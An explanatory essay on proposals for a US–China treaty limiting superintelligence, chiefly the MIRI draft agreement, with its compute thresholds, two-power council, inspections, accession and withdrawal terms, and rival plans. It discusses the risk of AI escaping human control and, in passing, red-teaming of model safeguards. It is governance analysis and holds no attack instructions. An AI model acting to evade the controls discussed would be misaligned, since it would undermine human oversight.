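# A US–China agreement as the first step toward a multilateral superintelligence treaty

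## What a bilateral-first treaty would be, and why the United States and China

A bilateral-first treaty on superintelligence is a proposed international agreement in which the United States and China would first agree on limits for the most advanced artificial intelligence, then invite other states to join. No such treaty exists, but in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

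The idea comes mostly from people who fear that AI could outgrow human control altogether. Among them are Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Their draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has the United States and China lead a coalition that other states join over time. They start with two rivals because, they argue, a country that stops development alone gives its lead to the country behind it.

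### Superintelligence, frontier AI and training compute

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" much more broadly. CBS News reported that, according to the White House, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". This usage includes ordinary chatbots, so a US–China deal on "super intelligence" might not address superintelligence in the strict sense.

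Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The frontier moves, and a treaty needs something more stable to measure. Most drafters reach for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where *C* is training compute, *N* the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that are active at each step, and *D* the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its model V3, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek then trained its reasoning model R1 on top of V3, and Scher and colleagues put R1 at roughly 4 × 10²⁴. For a sense of cost at the lower end, Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems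 by country since 2019* (2026) equates 10²³ operations with hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

Compute appeals to treaty drafters because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can look for. But compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's ability. Algorithms and data improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, and a fixed limit becomes looser over time. Outsiders also have to estimate most compute figures. AI companies already track their computing power, and Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) argue in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that governments should make them publish it.

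### The life of a treaty

Delegations negotiate the text of a treaty, and representatives then sign it. Signature usually does not yet bind a state to the terms, but it obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose while deciding whether to ratify. A state binds itself by ratifying the treaty. In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present have voted for it; in China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify. The treaty enters into force, and its duties begin to apply, when the parties meet a condition written into the text. For a treaty between two parties, this is usually the exchange of both ratifications. For a treaty among many, it is a minimum number of ratifications, sometimes including those of certain named states.

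A state that joins later does so by accession, a single act that has the same legal effect as signature and ratification together, and it accepts the text as it stands. Accession is possible only where the treaty provides for it or the existing parties agree, so a treaty between two states stays closed to others unless the two choose to open it. Parties can later amend the text. Under the default rule of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which codifies most of this practice, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, but many treaties set a different rule. Withdrawal also follows the treaty's terms, and arms agreements commonly let a party leave at a few months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

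Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. A treaty between the United States and China would therefore not, by itself, oblige France or India to stop a training run, though Washington and Beijing could press them to stop or offer them something in return.

### Who goes first

States could reach a superintelligence treaty in three ways, depending on who agrees first. The two leading powers could agree first and then open the treaty to other states. All states could negotiate together from the start, most likely through the United Nations. Or middle powers, meaning countries with real economic or technical weight such as France, India, Japan and South Korea, could agree among themselves and then try to persuade the two leading powers to join.

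The two governments favour different sequences. The Economist's *MAD problem*, published in May 2026, describes officials in Washington as favouring a bilateral approach. Since soon after ChatGPT's arrival in 2022, China has pushed for international cooperation, a UN body and a plan under which the West would share AI technology with poor countries. Among middle powers, the livelier debate is about capability. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), reports that some want to pool their resources and build frontier models and hardware together. Such a coalition could bargain over limits, or become a third developer that the United States and China would have to take into account in a two-power treaty.

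Negotiating bilaterally first only matters if countries that join later cannot restart the negotiation. To "lock in" a two-power understanding means settling its core terms before other countries join, so that they can accept or refuse those terms but not reopen them. The core terms would include the limit on training, the means of verification (how each party checks that the others comply), and the rule for changing either later.

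The United States and China could fix the terms more or less firmly before other states join. A joint statement by their leaders would commit them politically but leave every clause to be written. A treaty text that the two draft together and then put before other states would be harder to change, because both would have to agree to any revision. A treaty already in force between them, with a clause allowing others to join, would be harder still to change. Fixing the terms early protects the bargain between the two. If China has accepted inspections in exchange for a particular limit on training, changing that limit at a third country's request would reopen the question of inspections. The disadvantage is that states joining later take on obligations they had no part in writing. The MIRI draft would preserve the founders' advantage even after others join, through an executive council whose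 only initial members are the United States and China.

### The argument in four premises

Different authors put the case for bilateral-first in different ways, but it needs all of the following to be true:

1. The United States and China hold nearly all the capacity to reach superintelligence.
2. Two parties can settle terms faster than many.
3. Other states will then join, or the two powers can hold them back.
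4. All this happens before a third developer catches up.

The premise about capacity matters more than its place in the list suggests. If a third country could reach superintelligence alone, a pause by the two leaders would put that country ahead. Their capacity also gives them much of their ability to restrain others, and it determines how long they have to act before others catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A joint pause that nobody enforced on the rest of the world would last until the next developer caught up, "likely in a couple of years". These are rough judgements from 2025, and the second is less certain.

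### How much of the world's AI capacity the two countries hold

America and China together house 90% of the world's frontier computing power, according to *MAD problem*, "and so are the only ones with real regulatory clout". The figure matches an estimate for May 2025 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, and may well come from it. That estimate covers clusters of GPUs, the processors that do most AI work.

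In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* announced a better source, an explorer that uses customs records and domestic production data to work out where AI chips have ended up since 2022. Two other sources help to bracket its results. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) measures the electrical capacity of data centres of every kind, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects shares of AI computing power five years ahead.

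| What is counted | Date | United States | China | All other countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of GPU clusters | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI computing power, by where the chips ended up | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
| Power capacity of all data centres | 2026 | 56 GW (50%) | over 24 GW (22%) | about 31 GW (28%) | Everlyn and colleagues |
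| AI computing power, forecast | 2031 | about 69% | about 15% | about 16% | Europe 2031 |

The customs-based estimate deserves the most trust because it is recent, includes the chips that China makes for itself, and draws on records that cover nearly everything. The Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that the records are this complete because almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. The estimate puts the two countries at about 82% of the world's AI computing power, which leaves nearly a fifth elsewhere.

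Smuggling makes China's share of the world's computing power uncertain, but accounting for it strengthens the premise. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (the unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total near 2 million. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), counts 17.1 million worldwide in its annual AI Index, so China's share would be about 12%. It would be about 9% with the low estimate for smuggling and about 17% with the high one. Smuggled chips tend to pass through third countries. In 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Any count that assigns such chips to the country of transit understates what the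 two powers hold.

American companies also own most of the world's AI computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and other American companies owned some of the rest. Some of the chips in third countries therefore probably belong to American companies and are subject to American law as well as local law.

Stanford HAI finds that the world's AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70% of it is less than a year old, so countries' shares can shift quickly. In the first half of 2026 they shifted toward the United States, which took 78% of the new capacity, according to 何.

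### A lopsided pair

The United States has far more AI chips than China, so "two states hold nearly all the capacity" is misleading if it suggests that their shares are comparable. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts US computing power at roughly seven times China's, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times. The gap is wider at the largest sites. China had three of the world's 60 or so biggest AI data centres in July 2026, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that one Chinese site, Huawei's centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Measured by chips alone, China has less capacity than the rest of the world combined, even excluding the United States.

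China belongs in the pair because of what its companies do with those chips. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones, and in November Dan Wang put the gap at six to nine months. The economist Michael Spence saw "almost no measurable difference" in performance when Wang Keju interviewed him for *Economists call for closer Sino-US AI cooperation* (2026). That article ran in China Daily, a state newspaper, and Chan's account of a clear American lead across many benchmarks is more specific. But even a nine-month gap is short compared with the years a treaty may take.

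Other countries also account for little of the estimated training compute. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, added up the estimates for models in Epoch AI's database of notable systems and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of the total, as of August 2026. The database omits anything companies have not disclosed, and the sum excludes models without an estimate. It is still the closest available measure of who trains large models, rather than who owns chips, and it supports the premise better than any count of hardware does.

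### The nearest third country

The strongest developer outside the two countries is probably Mistral, in Paris. In October 2026 it released the weights (the trained parameters) of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, The Next Web reported. Parameter count is a poor guide to how close Mistral is to the frontier, because training compute depends on how many parameters are active and how much text the model is trained on. DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about one in eighteen of them at each step. But R1, which was built on V3, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and it would be surprising if a larger model released in late 2026 had taken less than 10²⁴, the level above which the MIRI draft would ban training.

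A country no longer needs to be a great power to carry out a run of that size. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so a thousand of them complete 10²⁴ operations in about a month. A run a thousand times larger, at 10²⁷, would take 100,000 H100s nine or ten months. Countries other than the United States and China together hold something like 3 million H100-equivalents, if their 18% share applies to Stanford HAI's total, but these chips are scattered among many owners, and someone would have to bring enough of them under one project.

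So the premise holds for the frontier as of late 2026 but fails at the level where a strict treaty would have to apply. How much this matters depends on how much computing power superintelligence takes. If it requires the largest data centres in the world, the two governments have jurisdiction over nearly everyone who could build it. But if better algorithms make it possible with a few thousand chips, many countries could build it, and some of the know-how is already public. Leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so a developer in a third country can start from a model a few months behind the frontier instead of training one from scratch.

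Most countries currently buy frontier AI rather than build it. In June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models, less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended Mythos to institutions in fifteen partner countries. The government later reversed the order. Winter-Levy and colleagues see the episode as a reminder of how much other governments depend on Washington for frontier AI. They also advise those governments to look for leverage in the supply chain, where the United States depends on other countries. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, while Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

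## The MIRI draft agreement for two states that others join later

The MIRI draft is a treaty text of fifteen articles, each with a commentary, that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 describes it as an agreement between the United States and China "to be later joined by other nations". Scher and colleagues offer the text as an illustration, call its numbers best guesses, and concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

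MIRI bases its case for starting with two states on estimates that a pause would last about six months if only the United States took part, and a couple of years if only the United States and China did. Its only cited source for these figures is an October 2025 comparison of models by country from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. That comparison can show how far behind a country is, but not how fast its developers would move once the leaders had stopped. MIRI would keep control with the two states after others join because, it argues, the agreement can adapt faster when fewer governments must agree to a change.

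### A council of two

The Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would set policy and the budget, approve inspections and appoint the head of the technical body beneath it. It would decide by consensus, so either government could block a proposal. MIRI expects that other powerful states, or states with leverage over AI development, might gain seats, and leaves the terms to negotiation. Both founders would have to consent to a new seat, and each new member would also get a veto. That gives the founders a reason to keep the council small, and MIRI says that the two may "perhaps ultimately" be the only members.

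The Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of tracking chips, checking how owners use them, policing research and testing new models. Its Director-General could change a training limit at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

Neither power would have to trust the technical body, because each would use its own intelligence agencies for verification and the body would have to give both powers everything it learned. Other parties would not be entitled to the same access.

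Any party could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the council approved, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and no country would have to accept more than twenty such visits a year. According to the commentary, the model is the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Under the MIRI draft, the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The two powers would partly make up for this by watching each other with satellites and spies, but a smaller party would have to rely on one of them to catch the other.

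### The limits, and what sixteen chips can do

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance report of code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
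| Post-training with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Only at declared and monitored sites |

Post-training means further training of a finished model, and the draft also counts any training of a model older than the agreement as post-training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Governments would have 120 days to find all clusters larger than this in their territory and move them to declared sites. This deadline looks unrealistic, since the paper's own appendix on locating chips allows two years for clusters of between 16 and 100 H100s.

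The limit on clusters is meant to make illegal training impractically slow on hardware that nobody monitors. For *n* chips, each with a peak speed of *p* operations per second and running at a fraction *u* of that speed, a training run of *C* operations takes

$$t = \frac{C}{n\,p\,u}.$$

An H100 performs up to 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the common 16-bit number format. At 40% utilisation, sixteen of them perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ per second. They would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in 18 days and the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ in five years. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's speed, and 50% utilisation, and get 7.3 days and two years. On either set of assumptions, the owner of a small cluster could pass the monitoring threshold undetected within weeks but would need years to reach the ban's.

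The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the limit on post-training. Sixteen H100s would reach the limit of 10²³ operations in six months, or in 73 days on the paper's assumptions. Someone could download a strong model with published weights and train it past the limit on hardware that no inspector visits. This would be illegal, but the other parties would probably learn of it only from an informant or an intelligence service. By the paper's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations each by mid-2025, and had released many of them openly.

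### Whether the limits survive the progress of 2026

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* justifies its limits partly by the fact that nobody knows how much computation it takes to reach dangerous capabilities. The limits can look excessive, because the largest training runs of 2025 caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI put those runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take sixteen H100s some 2,500 years.

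Limits on computation become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in under six years a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would match the largest runs of 2025 in capability. The safe size of an unmonitored cluster would shrink just as fast, from sixteen H100s to fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research into better AI chips.

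Progress has since sped up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, the error its models make in predicting unseen text. METR calculated from that record that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Neither measurement separates better algorithms from bigger computers, so neither can replace the threefold figure. But if algorithmic progress had doubled its pace, the computation needed would fall ninefold a year, and a run at the limit would match the largest runs of 2025 in under three years instead of six.

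A research ban cannot undo discoveries made before it takes effect, so the two governments would have to recalculate the limits when they sign, and probably lower them. Lower limits are harder to enforce because, according to the MIRI paper, clusters of fewer than 100 chips are likely to be difficult to find.

A larger problem is that the draft lets parties go on running existing models. Scher and colleagues allowed this because, as of August 2025, they did not think those models could contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption no longer holds, since METR's assessment attributes most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI's help with research. They anticipated this danger, writing that once a model can automate much of AI research, governments must also control what people use it for, which takes more invasive monitoring. The draft has only the beginnings of such controls.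 Its limits on training might still slow developers down, but an agreement signed in 2026 or later would also need detailed rules on the use of existing models.

### Entering the agreement

Although other states are supposed to join later, the draft has no article on accession and no condition for entry into force. The United States and China would therefore both have to consent before any other state could join, either case by case or through a clause they added later.

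A state that joined could own and run large clusters under monitoring. It could buy AI chips with a presumption of approval, but buying chipmaking equipment would require the consent of both powers. It could complain about another party, which would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. It would send a representative to the division that defines banned research and attend a review conference every three years. It could take part in council debates when invited but would have no vote.

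This matters most when the founders change the terms. The council can amend any article, and an amendment takes effect once the council's members agree. Other parties may suggest amendments, but the council can ignore them. A country that joined would therefore give up its default right under the Vienna Convention to decline an amendment. It would accept in advance whatever the United States and China later agreed, and could avoid an amendment only by withdrawing.

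The United States and China would also have a say in day-to-day decisions. Suppose a French company wants to train a model with 10²³ operations, a tenth of the banned amount. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to come to the data centre and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse.

Taiwan needs separate treatment because of its disputed status and its chip factories. MIRI suggests that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement without becoming a party, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons.

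### Staying out, and leaving

The agreement would also affect states that don't join. Under Article I, parties must help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to prevent the development of superintelligence in non-member states. The same article gives only parties the right to own or operate AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence if unsupervised. Article VI enforces this with a presumption that parties will refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to anyone outside the agreement. Parties would also need the technical body's authorisation to supply non-members with advanced non-AI chips. The draft lets non-members rent monitored chips over the internet, though the authors say parties could withdraw this access too.

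Article XII allows any party to take "protective actions" if there is credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in breach of the agreement's limits, or is about to. This applies even in countries that have not joined. The actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, sanctions and diplomacy come first. A party that uses force must explain its purpose publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat has ended.

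The legal basis for this is weak. The article relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, but that right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is hard to classify as an armed attack. Parties would promise not to treat a protective action as a provocation, but a non-member would not be bound by that promise and might retaliate. The council would review each action afterwards, but since it decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

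The draft has the usual clause allowing withdrawal in extraordinary events, but it requires twelve months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, the departing state must surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and afterwards it remains a possible target of protective actions. A small country might comply, but it seems much less likely that the United States would hand over its data centres under an arrangement China had approved, or that China would do so under one approved by the United States. Scher and colleagues admit that withdrawal is a difficult problem, and mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's chips.

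### From joint statements to accession

Appendix C presents one way the two governments might reach an agreement, as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. The scenario opens with a joint declaration by the two heads of state, including a pledge not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or election systems. Both countries also start to track their chips.

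In the second stage, senior officials would set up secure channels. The AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 resembles this step. The two countries would also notify each other before large training runs and exchange confidential yearly reports on the capabilities, hardware and data centre locations of their most consequential systems. Other countries could begin to disclose similar information voluntarily, in the same format.

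The third stage moves from disclosure to limits. The United States and China lead the negotiations on training, chips and research, and test verification methods on each other. The agreement takes effect in the fourth stage. Two later stages cover safety research and, eventually, building superintelligence under controls.

In MIRI's shorter version, other countries join once the United States and China have settled the limits, while diplomats try to persuade the holdouts. Third countries could therefore talk and disclose early, but the core terms would be largely fixed before most of them had to decide whether to join. The two leaders can keep their lead over everyone else while they negotiate. Once they stop advancing their AI, other developers start to close the gap, and MIRI estimates that the two would have only a couple of years to bring other countries in or hold them back.

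### Whether nearly all states would follow

Scher and colleagues expect the coalition to attract "nearly all other states, even if some are reluctant". They cite the influence of the two powers, a growing understanding of the danger, rewards such as access to AI infrastructure, and sanctions for states that still refuse. They do not test this prediction against any particular country. In their commentary, they concede that permanent members of the UN Security Council, and countries with large economies or armed forces, will join only if it serves their interests.

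It is plausible that most states would join. Most countries buy AI from abroad and train no large models, so they would give up little by joining and would lose their supply of chips by staying out. France would give up much more. Mistral's Large 4 probably took more computation than the draft allows, and under the agreement the company could neither train a successor on that scale nor do much to improve its existing models. Countries that could become the next developer would lose the most by joining, but their membership is also the most important.

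The NPT shows why getting nearly all states to join may not be enough. It has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left, and all four have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this record, and hold that even one superintelligence built outside their agreement would be comparable to a mass thermonuclear exchange. On that view, the agreement could not allow similar exceptions. Air strikes are not a believable threat against a holdout with nuclear weapons, so the coalition would depend mainly on denying it chips, which works only while the countries that make them cooperate.

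MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) points out shortcomings in the analogy with non-proliferation and compares the agreement instead to a defensive military alliance, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. In such an alliance, smaller members may accept the command of larger ones because they fear the enemy more. The comparison supports the draft only if the French, Indian and Russian governments come to fear superintelligence as much as MIRI does. Most would then probably join on almost any terms, but the terms would matter a great deal to governments that were less afraid.

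### The book's treaty, and the fairness of a two-member council

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text, differs from the agreement mainly in giving other countries far more decision-making power. It accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. It has the same limits on training and clusters, similar bans on research, the same powers against non-members and the same twelve months' notice.

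| | Treaty published with the book | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Most council decisions | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Challenge inspections | Majority of the council | Both members |
| Amendments | Any party can block | Council members decide for everyone |
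| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | An international agency reviews the plan; 30 days' silence normally counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Budget | All parties pay | Council members pay |

The book's treaty also creates a conference that elects the ten rotating members of the council, with one vote for each party. The international agency would keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation, and would then inform all parties, whereas the MIRI draft sends everything to Washington and Beijing. In August 2025, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) still proposed an international body to monitor AI development and enforce the bans. The November draft put the two powers in charge, which it justifies as a reflection of "underlying geopolitical realities".

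The justification has some merit. The United States and China would give up the most, since the limits bind them too and most of the affected chips are theirs. Each would also act as a check on the other. And under the book's rules, eight of fifteen council members could send inspectors into an American data centre even if both powers objected, which would make ratification in the US Senate very unlikely. The MIRI draft's comparison of its council with the board of governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency is less convincing, because that board has 35 members from every region and can decide by vote.

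The freeze would also preserve the lead that American and Chinese companies already have. They could keep running the best existing models, while nobody in other countries could train models as good. The draft does not require owners to share their models.

Some of this inequality goes beyond what the two powers need for their own security. Each needs a veto over changes to the limits and to verification to protect the bargain between them, but not the power to impose new duties on India or France without their consent. The founders could keep their vetoes and still let other parties refuse an amendment, as the Vienna Convention does by default. But when algorithms improved and the council lowered the limit on training, a party that refused the change could lawfully go on training at the old limit.

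## Other proposals for who should agree first

Most people who want the United States and China to agree first say far less than MIRI about what happens afterwards. Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, wanted Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to begin with a private conversation. In 2025 Thomas Friedman, in *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, presented a plan by Craig Mundie, former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, for both countries to build safety rules into their AI products. Otto Barten of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a treaty whose limits would apply only once AI came close to escaping human control. He described it in *Time* in 2024 and in the *South China Morning Post* in 2025.

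In late 2025, Alex Amadori and co-authors proposed that middle powers form a coalition and press the superpowers to join it. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a worldwide moratorium for the United Nations.

| Proposal | Who agrees first | On what | How other states come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissinger and Allison | The American and Chinese leaders | Preventing the most dangerous advances and uses of AI | Formal negotiations, "initially among countries with advanced AI programs" |
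| Friedman and Mundie | The United States and China | A safety check inside every AI system | To trade with the two, "your systems must comply with these principles" |
| Barten | Trump and Xi | Halting unsafe training when AI gets too close to loss of control | "Once China and the US lead, the rest of the world will follow" |
| Amadori and co-authors | Middle powers | Penalties for anyone who pursues superintelligence | Trade restrictions make it costly to stay out |
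| Miotti and Wasil | UN member states | A moratorium on dangerous AI development | No separate second step |

### What the two-power plans leave open

Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, argue that calls for a pause on AI or for a global governing body repeat the mistake of the Baruch Plan, because they ask leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. Under that plan, which the United States proposed at the United Nations in 1946, an international authority would have been the only owner of atomic weapons. The Soviet Union rejected it. The two rivals later limited their own arsenals and brought about the NPT. Kissinger and Allison also think AI is moving too fast for long negotiations.

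Their one-sentence second step refers to "countries with advanced AI programs", which could mean two countries or a dozen. In 2023 they considered only the United States and China able to train the most sophisticated models, but they also wanted scientists from "various countries" to join the preparatory talks. France or Britain might therefore have taken part in the first formal negotiation. They do not say whether states that joined later could change the framework, though they want it to include an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

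Their argument about sovereignty also counts against a strict treaty between two powers. They write that no great power in history has forgone a technology that it feared a competitor would use to threaten its survival. If so, Washington and Beijing would be no more willing to give up superintelligence bilaterally than at the UN. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which they cite, is a partial exception, since the US and the Soviet Union both wanted missile defences but accepted tight limits on them.

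Mundie's plan has the clearest method for bringing in third countries. Every AI system would contain a "trust adjudicator", which would check each action before the system took it. The adjudicator would apply the written laws of the country concerned and, where those gave no answer, widely shared moral beliefs. Three US–China working groups would handle the technology, the law and the diplomacy, and the diplomatic group would also devise protection against countries that refused. Companies in third countries would comply in order to sell to the world's two largest economies, much as exporters already meet European product standards, so their governments would not have to join an agreement.

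This pressure works on products that cross a border, but a government that trained a dangerous model for its own use would have no sales to lose. The plan also doesn't limit superintelligence, which Mundie expects and wants to govern. The adjudicator is little more than an idea. Friedman's evidence for it is a small experiment in which Mundie and colleagues trained a language model on 200 fables.

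Barten's treaty comes closer to a limit on superintelligence. Its parties would agree to halt potentially unsafe training once AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models, decided that AI was too close to loss of control. A developer could continue if it showed a regulator that the risk was below, say, 0.002% a year, which Barten gives as the accepted level for nuclear reactors. Nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system that precisely.

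*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) develops the idea into a fuller design, in which an international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause. Britain, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada all had such institutes by early 2025. Third countries would therefore share from the start in the most important decision, whether to pause, which the MIRI draft reserves for its two founders. China was outside the network, and Barten wants to bring it in.

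He is much less specific about why others would sign. In Time he wrote that the signatories "should include at least the U.S. and China", and that they would then have an interest in making sure nobody built uncontrollable AI elsewhere. That explains why the two would want other countries to join, but not why those countries would agree. The conditional design makes signing somewhat easier, because a promise to stop later requires little now. But the full burden would fall at once when the institutes declared the danger close, and a government that had signed because little was required at first might then leave.

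Some proposals have no second step in which other countries join. In *The AI Deal of the Century?* (RealClearWire, 2025), Jason Hausenloy calls for a US–China deal confined to superintelligence, and argues that the United States could enforce it on China "or anyone else" by threatening cyberattacks on data centres. Other countries would be subject to enforcement without being parties to the deal. In *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), Brundage and Werner expect Trump's preference for deals based on interests rather than values to favour bilateral agreements. They warn that others will find it increasingly easy to replicate American and Chinese systems, which is a good reason to include other states, but they don't propose a way to do so.

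### Starting with testing and incidents

Some specialists on US–China relations would begin with something much smaller than a treaty. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026), published in Foreign Affairs, proposes that the two countries share methods for testing models and building safeguards. They could compare how they organise red teams, groups that try to break a model's safety controls, without revealing which attacks succeeded. Other countries would help keep the conversation going. Britain, for example, could use the expertise of its AI Security Institute to talk to both sides when relations between them are bad.

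In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use as their model the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude from such precedents that talks between the two countries can last if they are regular and narrow, and if each side benefits.

Agreements of this kind can spread without other countries joining the original. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 to stop their warships and aircraft from provoking each other. It stayed bilateral, but Britain, West Germany, France and others later signed their own versions with Moscow. Governments could copy an AI incident agreement in the same way, and none would have to accept a text over which two others had the final say. But such an agreement would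 not limit anyone's AI training, and it could either make a later treaty easier to negotiate or take its place. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, thinks a grand bargain "may be too ambitious" but also warns that agreeing only on what is possible today could leave both countries with obsolete rules.

### The case for middle powers going first

Amadori and co-authors consider a country that cannot win the race. It can ally itself with a superpower and hope that the superpower will respect its sovereignty after gaining an overwhelming advantage. Even if that hope is justified, the ally has little influence over whether the superpower keeps control of its AI. The paper concludes that most middle powers would do better to stop everyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence.

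Middle powers lack the leading AI laboratories, but they have markets and suppliers. Their coalition would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and stop buying AI services from them. The agreement would set red lines for AI research, with penalties that increase with the danger of the work, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, embargoes and finally economic isolation. All members would act together, which would spread any retaliation among them. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence, but the legal basis would be as doubtful as in the MIRI draft, and they would be asserting it against two nuclear powers.

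The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. On rough figures for 2025, at market exchange rates, the European Union and India together have about 21% of GDP and 23% of population, so they could bring it into force on their own. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea have more than a quarter of world GDP but only about 9% of the population. A coalition of rich American allies would therefore need India or several other populous countries to join.

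As more states joined, non-members would lose more trade. The authors hope each superpower would eventually see that it could badly weaken the other by joining first. The superpower left outside would be isolated and have to follow. For the limits and inspections, they would use a text such as the technical articles of the MIRI draft.

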